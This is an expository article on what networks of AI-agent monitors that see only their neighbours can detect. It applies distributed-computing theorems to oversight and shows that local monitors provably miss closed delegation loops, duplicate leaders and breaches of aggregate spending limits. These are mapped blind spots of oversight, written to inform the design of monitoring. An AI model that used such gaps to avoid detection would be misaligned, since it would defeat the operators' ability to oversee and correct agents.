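# What a network of AI monitors can detect when each sees only its neighbours: limits from distributed computing

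## Monitors that see only their neighbours: the setting and the model

Decentralised oversight of AI agents divides the work of watching a large population of agents among many monitors, none of which sees the whole population. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a series of actions, often by passing part of the work to other agents. A monitor is a program, possibly an AI system itself, that watches one agent and decides whether to raise an alarm. Researchers in distributed computing, the branch of computer science that deals with networks of machines without a central controller, have studied since the 1980s what such a network can determine about itself when each machine exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Their theorems are about idealised networks, so applying them to AI monitors is an inference that holds only to the extent that real monitors match the idealisation.

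Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent needs a customs document. It passes the request to a freight broker's agent, which passes it to a carrier's agent, which engages a translation firm's agent, and so on through a dozen companies. Each company runs a monitor on its own agent. The carrier's monitor records the request from the broker and the request to the translation firm, but not who started the chain or what happened to the work later. Some failures show up in a single record, such as an agent sending out a customer's password, but others do not. For example, a request can return to a company that has already handled it, while every monitor along the way records an ordinary handover.

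### Why a central observer may be missing

Whether anyone can watch the whole chain depends on who governs it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the governance their agents share. A company that runs every agent can log everything in one place. When several companies share a platform, each one's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary unless the participants build a way to join them. Even a company with a complete record of its own agents can miss a pattern that spans several firms. On the open internet, no party has the authority to set up a common monitor. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that few organisations connect agents to one another by design, which means that long chains across companies are still mostly a future possibility.

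Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, take that prospect furthest. They describe a "patchwork" artificial general intelligence: a network of narrower agents that delegate to one another and can together do what people routinely do, although no single agent can. In their example of a financial report, one agent assigns the work, another searches for company filings, another extracts the figures and another analyses the trend. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would find none that could do a financial analyst's whole job. They write that centralised oversight may not be possible because responsibility in such a network is widely distributed. They still propose some central mechanisms for agent markets, including permanent activity records and real-time tracking of risk indicators, which assume that there is an operator able to install them.

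In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes work it would like to support, including ways to detect collusion and trace failures along chains of delegation when observers see only part of the traffic and the agents serve different principals. It also wants agents that keep a population stable where central mechanisms are undesirable or infeasible. Proponents of a more radical design compare it to an immune system. Every agent would watch others and be open to being watched, and once enough monitors flagged the same agent, the network would slow it, isolate it or shut it down. They argue that a deceptive agent would have to fool many observers at once, but this argument is much weaker if the observers share the same blind spots.

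*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) formally defines what it means for agents to act as a safety net for one another. A decision procedure has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful outcome, so an arrangement with (k + 1)-oversight protects against k rogue agents that collude. The definition covers which agents could have stopped a harm, but not whether any of them could have noticed it coming.

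The same difficulty has led other designers to return to more centralised monitoring. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a separate layer of monitors with access to the whole conversation because, according to the paper, an individual agent has only its own part and so cannot detect collusion or coordinated manipulation. The limits on local monitors matter mainly where nobody can build such a layer or nobody has done so.

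### The interaction graph

Those limits can be stated exactly by modelling the agents as a network, called the interaction graph. Each node is an agent together with its monitor. A link joins two nodes if their agents deal with each other directly, and linked nodes are called neighbours. The number of nodes is n. The distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest route between them, and the diameter is the largest distance between any two nodes. For example, twelve agents in a row have a diameter of 11, and linking the two ends to form a ring reduces it to 6.

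Every node also has an identifier, a number that no other node shares. The identifier does not indicate where the node is in the network.

### Rounds of messages and the radius of a view

The standard setting for such questions is the LOCAL model, which Fraigniaud, Korman and Peleg (2010) describe in *Local Distributed Decision*. All nodes start at the same moment, each with only its own identifier and a local input. For a monitor, that input would be its record of its own agent and that agent's links. In each round that follows, every node sends a message to each of its neighbours, receives their messages, and computes. After some number of rounds, each node stops and produces an output.

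Messages can be any length and computation is unlimited. Algorithms are measured only by the number of rounds they take. Feuilloley (2019) explains in *Introduction to local certification* that the model leaves out late messages, failures and limited bandwidth to isolate the time that information takes to spread.

Since messages have no size limit, a node loses nothing by forwarding everything it has. *Generalizing Brooks' theorem via Partial Coloring is Hard Classically and Locally* (2025) traces the consequence round by round. A node's view of radius r is the part of the graph within r links of it, including all identifiers and inputs there. Before the first round, each node has a view of radius 0, which is just itself. Suppose that after i rounds every node has its view of radius i, and that in the next round each node sends this view to all its neighbours. If a node w is i + 1 links from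 a node v, then a shortest route from v to w passes through a neighbour u of v that is i links from w, so w is in the view that u sends to v. By combining the views from all its neighbours, v obtains its view of radius i + 1. It needs the identifiers to tell when two neighbours' views contain the same node.

Nothing from further away can arrive in time. News crosses one link per round, so a fact that lies r + 1 links from v cannot influence what v does within r rounds. For any deterministic procedure of r rounds there is therefore a fixed function f such that

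output of v = f(view of radius r around v).

Conversely, given any such f, the nodes can gather their views in r rounds and then apply f, which are the two stages that Fraigniaud and colleagues describe. The number of rounds therefore equals the radius of the view, and two nodes with identical views must produce identical outputs.

Definitions of the view differ by one round at its edge. A link between two nodes that are both exactly r links away takes an extra round to report, so *Almost Lossless Transfer for Cuttable Distributed Problems* (2026) defines the view more carefully. The difference does not affect results about how the radius must grow with n.

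With enough rounds, the monitors can do without a central observer. *Faster MPC Algorithms for Approximate Allocation in Uniformly Sparse Graphs* (2025) notes that every node in a graph of diameter D can learn the whole graph in D rounds, and Fraigniaud and colleagues point out that in a network of n nodes, n rounds are enough to decide any property that a computer can decide. How much this helps depends on the shape of the network. If one broker deals with every other agent, the diameter is 2 however many agents there are, and the broker's monitor is effectively a central observer. In a row of a million agents, the diameter is 999,999. The theory therefore concentrates on what monitors can establish within a fixed radius as the network grows.

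### The alarm rule

Each monitor reaches its own verdict, and a rule must combine the separate verdicts into one. The convention in distributed computing is that every monitor must accept a good state, which it does by staying silent, and at least one must raise an alarm in a bad state. It doesn't matter which monitor raises the alarm or how many do, but even one false alarm in a good state breaks the rule.

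The rule comes from fault-tolerant systems. Feuilloley explains that the nodes of such a system keep checking their neighbours after reaching a correct configuration, and that a single node that detects an error can start a recovery procedure, such as resetting the whole network. Nobody has to count votes, which would require information from the whole network. In AI oversight, a single alarm could plausibly trigger a similar response, such as halting a task or calling in a human investigator, although an operator who already handles a small but steady number of false alarms would find the rule stricter than necessary.

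A property is locally checkable if monitors with some fixed radius can satisfy the alarm rule in networks of every size, with no added information. To prove that a property is not locally checkable, one looks for a bad state in which every monitor's view also occurs in some good state. No monitor can then raise an alarm in the bad state without also raising a false alarm in a good one.

Checking a state can take fewer rounds than producing one. Suppose that each company must hire an outside auditor for its agent, and that two agents that deal with each other must not share an auditor. The monitors can check a list of who has hired whom in one round. Each compares its agent's auditor with those of the neighbours and raises an alarm if it finds a match. This is graph colouring, with auditors for colours. Agreeing on a list is harder, because neighbours that choose at the same moment may choose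 alike and then have to break the tie. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a proof by Nathan Linial that no fixed number of rounds is enough to colour rings of every size with three colours. In *It does not matter how you define locally checkable labelings*, Cruciani, Das and colleagues (2026) compare problems of this type with those in the class NP in ordinary computing, whose solutions are easy to verify even when they are hard to find.

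Oversight involves both kinds of task. Deciding whether the agents' current dealings are acceptable is a checking task. If the monitors must first divide up the monitoring, for example by choosing which of them will audit which neighbours, that is a construction task.

### What the model assumes

The LOCAL model owes its clarity to a set of assumptions, and each of them could fail for AI monitors.

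- Each monitor has a correct list of the agents that its own agent deals with, and monitors exchange messages along those links and no others. An agent with an unrecorded channel would falsify the list. Monitors that can write to anyone would no longer be confined to the graph, a case for which the theory has separate models with small messages.
- The rounds run in step, no message is late, and the graph stands still while the monitors examine it. Reid and colleagues list among their risk factors that agents can open new channels while they run.
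- Messages and computation have no limit. In practice a company would have to give its neighbours the full records of its monitor, and they would pass those records on to companies it has never heard of.
- Every node follows the procedure and none of them fails. A monitor that an agent has subverted, or one whose owner prefers silence, falls outside the model.
- All nodes run the same program, as *LCLs Beyond Bounded Degrees* (2026) states, and only their identifiers, inputs and positions set them apart. Monitors built on one language model might come close to this, but they could also share errors of judgement, for which the LOCAL model has no counterpart.

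Versions of the model also differ on whether the nodes are given n. In *Almost Lossless Transfer for Cuttable Distributed Problems* they are not, which seems more realistic for an open population of agents that nobody has counted.

Assuming unlimited messages and perfect honesty favours the monitors, so an impossibility result proved under these assumptions also holds for monitors that have less bandwidth or cannot trust each other. But restricting messages to the interaction graph hinders the monitors, and a result that depends on this restriction may not hold if distant monitors can contact each other directly.

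### Twelve agents and one task

The request that comes back to where it started is a good test case because loops among agents do occur. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 faults, in 47 projects, that let agents go on calling models, tools or one another without an effective limit. Fourteen of the faults were conversations among several agents with no cap on the number of turns. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents in a live deployment, with access to email, chat and files, were prone to conversational loops that used up resources. Hou and colleagues used a tool that reads a project's whole source code, which gave them nearly the view of a central observer. A loop through a dozen separate companies is an extrapolation from such cases, and nobody would have access to all of its code.

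Suppose twelve agents, each at a different company, pass a task along a chain. Each monitor records who handed the task to its agent and whom its agent handed it to. In the good state, the last agent does the work and the answer travels back along the chain. In the bad state, the last agent has handed the task to the first, so every agent is waiting for the next one and nobody does the work.

In this case, the identifiers are arbitrary, so agent 407 may hand the task to agent 12, and the monitors can't infer the sequence from the numbers. Each agent rewords the request, so none of them recognises it when it returns. The monitors' records don't include the human customer's order that started the chain. The task also carries no counter. A counter would be a form of certificate, which is extra information that helps monitors check a property.

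At radius 2, a monitor well inside the chain sees five agents in a row, with its own in the middle. In the closed loop, every monitor has a view of that shape. The alarm rule requires all twelve monitors to stay silent if the chain ends and at least one to raise an alarm if it has closed. At radius 6, each monitor would see the entire loop, but a longer chain would need a larger radius, and the monitors may not be given its length. The problem is to find a program that satisfies the rule at one fixed radius for chains and loops of every length, or to prove that none exists.

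## Theorems: properties that can and cannot be checked without help

No such program exists. The proof compares the loop with two chains of the same twelve agents and relies only on the fact that monitors with identical views produce identical outputs.

### Every view in the loop also occurs in a chain

Let the identifiers be the numbers 1 to 12, and consider three networks:

- the loop: 1 → 2 → … → 12 → 1
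- chain A: 1 → 2 → … → 12
- chain B: 7 → 8 → … → 12 → 1 → … → 6

Chain A is the loop without the handover from agent 12 to agent 1, and chain B is the loop without the handover from agent 6 to agent 7. Both chains end, so both are good states, and all twelve monitors must stay silent in them.

Suppose the monitors have radius 2. A chain's records differ from the loop's only at its two end agents, because the first has no sender and the last has no recipient. A monitor at least three links from both ends therefore has the same view in the chain as in the loop. This is true of the monitors of agents 4 to 9 in chain A and of agents 10, 11, 12, 1, 2 and 3 in chain B, which together make up all twelve monitors.

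To detect the loop, at least one monitor in it must raise an alarm. If the monitor of agent 5 does so, it also raises a false alarm in chain A, where it has the same view. If the monitor of agent 11 does so, it raises a false alarm in chain B for the same reason. Each of the other ten monitors also has the same view in chain A or chain B, so every program either misses the loop or raises a false alarm in a chain.

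For a general radius r, a chain of n agents has n − 2r − 2 monitors that see neither end. Two chains cut at opposite points cover the whole loop once this number reaches n/2, which happens when n is at least 4r + 4. Using a separate chain for each monitor, cut on the far side of the loop from it, extends the argument to any loop of at least 2r + 3 agents. With twelve agents, the argument holds up to radius 4. At radius 5, a monitor sees eleven agents, and the records at the two edges of its view name the same twelfth agent, so it can tell that the loop has closed. Monitors with a larger radius still fail on longer loops. With radius 100, for example, they fail on a loop of 203 agents. *Local Distributed Decision*, by Fraigniaud and colleagues, uses a loop of 4n nodes and two chains to show that no radius that grows more slowly than the network is enough for the task.

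All three networks contain the same twelve agents, so neither a complete membership list nor the value of n would help the monitors.

### Why distinct identifiers do not help

Feuilloley points out that the result would follow almost immediately if the monitors had no identifiers. All monitors in a loop would have the same view, so all would have to raise the alarm, and so would any monitor in the middle of a long chain.

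Identifiers remove this symmetry and could be used to choose which monitor raises the alarm, but they show nothing about what lies beyond a monitor's view. For example, a monitor could raise the alarm if it sees no end and its own agent has the lowest identifier in view. In the loop of twelve, the monitor of agent 1 would do so at radius 2, since it sees agents 11, 12, 1, 2 and 3. It sees exactly the same agents in chain B, so it would raise the alarm there too.

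*On the Impact of Identifiers on Local Decision* (Fraigniaud, Halldórsson and Korman, 2012) compares ordinary monitors with anonymous ones, which see the shape of their surroundings and all the inputs there but no identifiers. It proves that anonymous monitors can check just as much if each has some upper bound on n, however loose. The bound matters because identifiers reveal a little about the network's size. Among n different positive whole numbers, at least one is n or larger. The paper also conjectures that identifiers never matter for local checking, but *What can be decided locally without identifiers?* (2013) disproved this. In one counterexample, every node's input includes a computer program, and each node runs it for the number of steps given by its identifier. It is hard to think of a requirement on AI agents that would look like this.

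### The opposite task is easy

Monitors can easily do the reverse: accept loops and reject chains. Suppose agents from twelve companies take turns watching a shared mailbox, in a rota that should repeat forever. If the rota breaks, the agent at the break has nobody to hand over to, and its monitor raises the alarm without help from other monitors.

The difference arises because the alarm rule requires a good state to look acceptable everywhere but a bad state to leave evidence in only one place. A broken rota leaves such evidence, but a closed loop doesn't. *Survey of Distributed Decision* (Feuilloley and Fraigniaud, 2016) gives colouring as another example of this asymmetry, since checking that a colouring is invalid may require long-distance communication. Requiring all monitors, or a majority, to reject a bad state would not help, because most of the classical problems would then need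 long-distance communication.

A more useful change is to let a central party interpret the reports. In the running example, each monitor could report one bit indicating whether its agent is at an end, and the collector would declare a loop if no monitor reported an end. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud describe a more general result. When the number of links per node has a fixed limit, a fixed number of bits from each node is enough to detect whether a connected network contains a loop, although the number of bits has to grow with that limit. This suggests that, in AI oversight, a very small central service could replace a great deal of local effort. The collector would still have to know which reports concern the same task, which is not obvious when each agent rewords the request.

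### Properties that a fixed radius can check

*What Can Be Computed Locally?* (Naor and Stockmeyer, 1995) gave the first general description of what neighbours can verify. It defines a locally checkable labelling by a radius, the labels that nodes can receive as inputs, the labels they can give as outputs, and a list of permitted neighbourhoods. Both sets of labels and the list must be finite. Each permitted neighbourhood is a small labelled graph with one node marked as its centre. A labelling of the whole network is valid if the surroundings of every node, out to the given radius, match an entry in the list. The definition assumes a fixed limit on the number of links per node, since otherwise the list could be infinite. It is still widely used, and *Is a LOCAL algorithm computable?* (2026) describes it as perhaps the most popular, and the most restrictive, way to define a reasonable problem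 on a network.

The assignment of auditors to agents is a labelling of this type. The permitted neighbourhoods have radius 1, and the central agent's auditor differs from every neighbour's auditor. A maximal matching is another such labelling. Agents pair up with neighbours to audit each other, no agent belongs to two pairs, and no two neighbours both lack a partner. Each monitor can check its own agent's pairing and, if its agent has no partner, check whether any neighbour also lacks one.

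Some properties that seem to concern the whole network can be checked locally. *Locally Checkable Proofs* (Göös and Suomela, 2011) gives the example of Eulerian graphs. A connected network is Eulerian if some round trip uses every link exactly once. Euler's theorem shows that such a trip exists exactly when every node has an even number of links, so each monitor only needs to count its own agent's links. Line graphs, a less familiar example, are networks whose nodes stand for the links of some other network. A network is a line graph if it contains none of nine small forbidden patterns, and monitors can look for all nine within a fixed radius. Fraigniaud and colleagues point out that any family with a finite list of forbidden patterns can be checked locally in the same way, but that finding such a list often takes substantial mathematics.

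They also define a broader class, LD(t) ("local decision"), which contains every property that nodes can check in t rounds under the alarm rule. For constant t, it includes all locally checkable labellings and more, because it doesn't limit the number of links per node or the size of the inputs. LD(t) probably suits AI monitoring better, since a broker's agent may deal with thousands of others and records contain free text. Even so, Göös and Suomela remark that very few properties are locally checkable.

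A property is checkable at radius r if and only if every bad network contains at least one view of radius r that occurs in no good network. The monitors can then raise an alarm whenever they see such a view, and they will never do so in a good network. If a bad network contains no such view, as in the loop, each of its monitors sees a view that also occurs in some good network, so all of them must stay silent to avoid false alarms. This assumes that a program can recognise the offending views, which is not guaranteed when there are infinitely many of them.

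### Properties that need a view of almost everything

The requirement that a network has at most one leader fails this test. Suppose that two agents at opposite ends of a long chain both act as leader, coordinating the same project. A monitor whose view has a small radius sees one leader or none, either of which is normal. To detect the conflict, a monitor must see both leaders, which requires a radius of at least half the distance between them.

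Whether a network is bipartite is equally hard to check. A network is bipartite if its nodes can be split into two groups with every link running between the groups, as in a market where buyers deal only with sellers. A ring of 14 agents is bipartite and a ring of 13 is not, because alternating the groups around an odd ring leaves two members of the same group next to each other. But at radius 2, a monitor sees five agents in a row in both rings. Göös and Suomela use odd and even rings to show that the radius must grow in proportion to n. If each agent declares its group, the task becomes a colouring check, so a certificate of one bit per agent is enough.

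Planarity also cannot be checked without help. A network is planar if it can be drawn on paper with no links crossing, and Fraigniaud and colleagues list planarity among the properties that no radius well below n can check. Suppose each of five hubs is connected to the other four through long chains of intermediaries. This network cannot be drawn without a crossing, yet every small view contains either a piece of chain or one hub with four chains leaving it, and both occur in planar networks.

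The paper's consensus example is closer to the concerns of AI oversight. Each node starts with a proposal and ends with a decision, and the state is good if all nodes decide on the same value and at least one of them proposed it. Nodes can check that everyone agrees by comparing decisions with their neighbours, because any disagreement in a connected network shows up across some link. This doesn't establish that any node proposed the value, since a monitor that sees no proposer can't rule out one further away. Similarly, monitors of AI agents could confirm that all agents are following the same instruction, but not that any agent in the network had issued it.

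The same test applies to requirements that the theoretical papers do not discuss. Suppose a customer sets a spending limit of $100 for a task, and each of the twelve agents in a chain spends $10. At radius 2, a monitor's view accounts for at most $50, and it would look the same if the agents outside it had spent nothing. Without added information, local monitors therefore can't enforce a limit on the total, although they can enforce a limit on each agent. This is an inference from the model, and it assumes that the agents don't pass a running total along with the task.

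### Monitors that toss coins

All of these results concern deterministic monitors and a rule that allows no errors. One natural response is to accept some errors and let the monitors act at random. Fraigniaud and colleagues define a randomised version of the alarm rule with two numbers:

- p is the guaranteed probability that all monitors stay silent in a good network.
- q is the guaranteed probability that at least one monitor raises an alarm in a bad network.

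The rate of false alarms is thus at most 1 − p, and the rate of missed violations is at most 1 − q. Each monitor tosses its own coins independently. The deterministic rule is the case p = q = 1.

One algorithm for checking that there is at most one leader uses no messages. A monitor always stays silent if its agent is not a leader. If its agent is a leader, the monitor stays silent with probability p and otherwise raises an alarm.

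If the network has one leader, all monitors stay silent with probability p, and if it has none, they always do. If it has two, both of the relevant monitors stay silent with probability p × p = p², so at least one raises an alarm with probability 1 − p². Further leaders only increase this probability. The algorithm therefore achieves q = 1 − p², or

p² + q = 1.

This works however far apart the leaders are, because two leaders' monitors are more likely than one to produce an alarm, even though they learn nothing about each other. No deterministic monitors with a small radius can do the task.

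The two guarantees are equal when p² + p = 1, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Good networks then pass about 61.8% of the time, and the monitors catch two leaders equally often. Few operators would accept false alarms in 38% of good networks. If good networks must pass 99% of the time, q falls to 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, so the monitors catch two leaders about 2% of the time. At that setting, a network would need 69 leaders for the monitors to have an even chance of raising an alarm.

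The alarms also carry little information. With this algorithm, an alarm is 1 + p times as likely with two leaders as with one, and this ratio is always less than two. An investigator who put the odds of a second leader at 1 to 100 would raise them to no more than 1 to 50 after an alarm. These figures assume that the monitors flip independent coins. If the two monitors always raised their alarms together, q would be only 1 − p.

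### Why no fast algorithm does better

Monitors checking that there is at most one leader can't improve on these numbers by exchanging messages, unless the radius grows in proportion to the size of the network. The proof derives this limit from the monitors' false alarm guarantee.

A long chain with no leader is a good network, and it can be divided into many separate stretches. If every stretch had a probability greater than some small δ of producing an alarm, the probability that all of them stayed silent would shrink towards zero as their number grew, because stretches that are far enough apart depend on different coins. That probability would eventually fall below p, and the guarantee would fail. At least one stretch must therefore be quiet, meaning that it produces an alarm with probability at most δ.

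Suppose one leader is far to the left of the quiet stretch and another is far to the right. The monitors on the left can't see the right-hand leader, so they all stay silent with probability at least p, as they would in a good network with one leader. The same is true on the right. If the quiet stretch is long enough, the two sides depend on different coins, so both stay silent with probability at least p². Allowing for the chance that a monitor in the quiet stretch raises an alarm, the whole network stays silent with probability at least p² − δ. The monitors therefore detect the two leaders with probability at most 1 − p² + δ, and δ can be made arbitrarily small in a long enough chain.

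The theorem in *Local Distributed Decision* extends this to all hereditary properties. A property is hereditary if a good network stays good after losing nodes, as long as the remaining nodes are still connected. Valid colouring, planarity, the absence of loops and the presence of at most one leader are all hereditary. The theorem states that if randomised monitors can check a hereditary property in t rounds with p² + q > 1, deterministic monitors can check it without error in a number of rounds proportional to t.

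The proof builds a deterministic check in which each monitor gathers a view several times larger than before and stays silent if that view, taken as a network in its own right, would be good. This check raises no false alarms because every connected piece of a good network is good. To rule out missed violations, Fraigniaud and colleagues show that two good pieces with a wide enough overlap combine into a good whole. If the combination were bad, then by the quiet-stretch argument the randomised monitors would stay silent there with probability close to p² or more. But they may stay silent in a bad network with probability at most 1 − q, which is less than p² when p² + q > 1. Adding one piece after another then shows that a network whose large views are all good must itself be good.

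The theorem's contrapositive limits what randomised monitors can do. Deterministic monitors with a small radius can't check for a second leader, a loop or a failure of planarity, so randomised monitors with a small radius can't achieve p² + q > 1 for any of these. A monitor built on a language model may judge the same record differently on different occasions, so it seems reasonable to treat it as a randomised monitor. If so, the limit applies however capable the model is, provided that its randomness is independent of the other monitors' and it has no information from outside its view.

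### Repeating the check

In ordinary computing, a randomised program that is right somewhat more often than not can be made almost perfectly reliable by running it many times and taking the most frequent answer. This technique, called boosting, doesn't carry over to networks of monitors. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud explain that in a bad network, a different monitor may raise the alarm on each run. No monitor then raises an alarm more than once, and none can tell how many runs produced an alarm somewhere in the network.

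The monitors can run the check k times and raise an alarm if any run triggers one. This changes p to pᵏ and q to 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, so q rises and p falls. For example, 50 runs of the leader algorithm with p = 0.99 catch two leaders 63% of the time, but good networks pass only about 61% of the time. With these new values of p and q, the sum p² + q is still exactly 1.

Fraigniaud, Korman and colleagues (2012), in *Randomized Distributed Decision*, examined how far any method could improve the two probabilities. They considered networks in which at most k nodes may hold some special status. The algorithm is the same as before, except that each selected node stays silent with probability p^(1/k). If exactly k nodes are selected, they all stay silent with probability p. If k + 1 are selected, at least one raises an alarm with probability 1 − p^(1 + 1/k), which gives

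p^(1 + 1/k) + q = 1.

There is a proof that no algorithm with a radius well below n can exceed this value. The case k = 1 is the leader problem, and larger values of k are harder. With a limit of ten, for instance, the monitors must distinguish ten selected nodes from eleven, and one more coin makes little difference. The limits form an infinite series of levels, each strictly weaker than the one before, and no general method of boosting can turn an algorithm for one level into one for the level above.

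The closed loop is harder to detect than any of these. The same paper proves that fast randomised monitors can't distinguish networks without loops from networks with them for any p + q > 1. Monitors that ignore their input and always stay silent already achieve p + q = 1, so tossing coins doesn't help with the running example. This follows from the quiet-stretch argument. In a long loop, some stretch of monitors must be quiet. Cutting the loop in the middle of that stretch produces a chain, and only monitors within the stretch notice the cut. The others stay silent with probability at least p, as they must in a chain, so the whole loop stays silent with probability at least p − δ.

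Suppose monitors with radius 2 raise a false alarm in at most 1% of chains. A loop of 112 agents has room for eleven stretches of six monitors each, far enough apart that no two stretches share coins. If each stretch had more than a 0.1% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm among the eleven would exceed 1%. At least one stretch therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of an alarm, and the monitors detect the loop at most 1.1% of the time.

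The table compares the highest detection rates that monitors with a small radius can guarantee in large networks.

| Good networks that pass | Two leaders where one is allowed | Eleven where ten are allowed | A closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 53% | 50% |
| 61.8% | 61.8% | 41% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

### Where the threshold fails

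The threshold p² + q = 1 does not hold for all properties. The 2012 paper on boosting conjectured that it held for every property, hereditary or not, and proved this for chains with a finite set of possible inputs and a constant number of rounds. The journal version, *Randomized Distributed Decision* by Fraigniaud, Göös and colleagues, disproves the conjecture by constructing a non-hereditary property that randomised monitors can check in a constant number of rounds with p² + q > 1, but that deterministic monitors with a small radius can't check. Deterministic monitors need a radius of order n according to its introduction, or order √n according to the survey by Feuilloley and Fraigniaud, so the radius has no fixed limit in either case.

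Many oversight requirements are not hereditary, so the theorem about hereditary properties doesn't cover them, and each needs its own argument. For example, "at least one agent has a human contact" is not hereditary, because removing the only such agent turns a good network into a bad one. This requirement is as hard to check as the loop, because a network with no human contact looks the same to almost every monitor as a network with one contact far away.

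Advance knowledge about the possible states can also move the threshold. Suppose we know that there is either at most 1 leader or at least 100, perhaps because the only plausible cause of extra leaders is a faulty update that reaches many agents at once. The original zero-round algorithm then detects the bad state with probability at least 1 − p¹⁰⁰. With p = 0.99 this is 63%, compared with 2% for a single extra leader. Deterministic monitors with a small radius would still miss the bad state if the 100 leaders were far enough apart.

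## Theorems: how many rounds monitors need to organise themselves

Besides detecting problems, the monitors in a network have to decide beforehand which of them watches what, and agree on a response once one of them raises an alarm. Both are construction tasks, and the best-known lower bounds in the LOCAL model are for such tasks. These bounds limit how fast monitors can organise themselves but don't limit what they can detect.

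Most of these theorems give only an order of growth, without the constant factor. Applying them to AI monitors is again an inference.

### Giving neighbours different roles

Neighbouring monitors might run different detection software, so that one may catch what the other misses. Assigning the software is again a graph colouring problem, with software products instead of auditors as the colours. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) turns such problems into tests for language-model agents and also treats colouring as a way to assign roles.

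Suppose n agents in a ring must each choose one of three products, and no two neighbours may choose the same one. *New Hardness Results for the LOCAL Model via a Simple Self-Reduction* (Balliu, Casagrande and colleagues, 2025) credits Linial with proving that deterministic agents need at least on the order of log* n rounds, and Moni Naor with extending the result to agents that toss coins. The function log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. Starting from a million, the results are 19.9, 4.3, 2.1, 1.08 and 0.11, so log* of a million is 5. It stays at 5 up to 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

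A short version of the proof makes the task easier for the monitors by letting them tell left from right and using the numbers 1 to n as their identifiers. After T rounds, a monitor sees k = 2T + 1 identifiers in a row. The proof uses only stretches where the identifiers increase from left to right. On these stretches, the program is a function that assigns a colour to every increasing list of k identifiers. The lists (x₁, …, xₖ) and (x₂, …, xₖ₊₁) must get different colours, because they could be the views of two neighbours.

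We can now shorten the lists by one identifier. The new colour of (x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) is the set of all old colours that the program could assign once one more identifier is added on the right. Suppose (x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) and (x₂, …, xₖ) had the same set. The old colour of (x₁, …, xₖ) is in the first list's set, so it would also be in the second's. Some xₖ₊₁ would then give (x₂, …, xₖ₊₁) the same old colour as (x₁, …, xₖ), and the original program would fail on two neighbours. The new function is therefore also a valid colouring, but it may need 2ᶜ colours where the old one needed c.

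After 2T such steps, each list contains a single identifier. Any two identifiers can be neighbours, so all n of them need different colours. If the program takes one round, the number of colours grows from 3 to 8 and then to 256, so one round can't be enough for a ring of more than 256 agents. In general, T must be at least ½ log* n − 1. The bound grows so slowly that this argument excludes two rounds only for rings of more than 2^(2^256) agents, which is more than could ever exist.

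Kuhn, Moscibroda and Wattenhofer (2010), in *Local Computation*, note that an algorithm by Richard Cole and Uzi Vishkin matches Linial's bound. Each monitor starts with its identifier, in binary, as its colour. In each round, it finds the lowest position where its colour differs from that of the next monitor in the ring. Its new colour is that position together with its own digit there. Two neighbours can't get the same new colour, since they would need the same digit at a position where they differ. With a million identifiers, each has 20 binary digits, so the first round leaves 2 × 20 = 40 colours, and the next three leave 12, 8 and 6. Three more rounds remove one colour each, leaving three colours after seven rounds in all.

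### Covering every link with few monitors

If a strong monitor is too expensive to run on every agent, an operator can run it on only some agents, chosen so that every link has a monitor on at least one end. Such a set is called a vertex cover, and smaller ones are better. Grötschla and colleagues also interpret a vertex cover as a set of monitors aware of every interaction, but they require only that no member be redundant, which is much weaker than requiring the set to be small. If one broker deals with 10,000 clients, the set of all 10,000 clients meets their requirement, although the broker alone would cover every link.

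Kuhn and colleagues proved how far local choices can fall short of the smallest cover. Let Δ be the largest number of links at any node. For every k, there are networks in which any algorithm that runs for k rounds, randomised or not, produces a cover larger than the smallest one by a factor of at least order

n^((1 − o(1))/(4k²)) / k and Δ^(1/(k + 1)) / k,

where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. To stay within a constant factor of the smallest cover, or even within a fixed power of log n, the nodes therefore need at least order √(log n / log log n) rounds and order log Δ / log log Δ rounds. This holds even if every node has a complete map of the network, because a node may still not know where on the map it is.

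The construction makes two kinds of neighbour look alike when only one of them is worth choosing. For example, suppose a market has 1,000,000 clients, 10,000 brokers, 10,000 suppliers and 100 banks. Each client deals with one broker and 100 suppliers, and each broker deals with 100 clients and one bank. The brokers and suppliers together cover every link, so 20,000 monitors are enough. But if the records contain only identifiers, a client's monitor and a broker's monitor each have a list of 101 contacts and no other information.

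At least one of the two monitors on each link between a client and a broker must join the cover. With random identifiers, both monitors are equally likely to join, so each joins with probability at least one half. On average, at least 500,000 clients' monitors join, which is 25 times as many as necessary.

One more exchange of messages would reveal the difference, because only clients deal with suppliers, and each supplier has 10,000 contacts. Kuhn and colleagues add groups of nodes to even out these numbers, which moves the difference one link further away, and repeat this until the difference lies beyond radius k. They also avoid short loops, so that every view is a tree. Coupette and Lenzen (2020), in *A Breezing Proof of the KMW Bound*, give a simpler proof that the views match, using an algorithm that pairs up the nodes in two views one by one. They add that letting nodes know their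 own contacts at the start weakens the bound by only one round. Each extra round requires a larger network whose hubs have more contacts, so the guaranteed waste shrinks as k grows.

### Choosing one investigator or one verdict

After an alarm, the monitors may have to choose one of themselves to investigate. This takes no rounds if the operator has appointed an investigator in advance. Otherwise, the number of rounds depends on the network's diameter, D.

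To see why, suppose a program runs for r rounds and elects exactly one leader in every ring of n monitors. We run it on two rings that have no identifiers in common. From each ring, we cut out the leader and the r + 1 monitors on each side, then join the two pieces into a new ring of n monitors, using other monitors to fill any gap. Both leaders have the same views as before, so both become leader again, and the program fails. The pieces fit whenever n is at least 4r + 6. A correct program therefore needs more than (n − 6)/4 rounds, or about half the ring's diameter.

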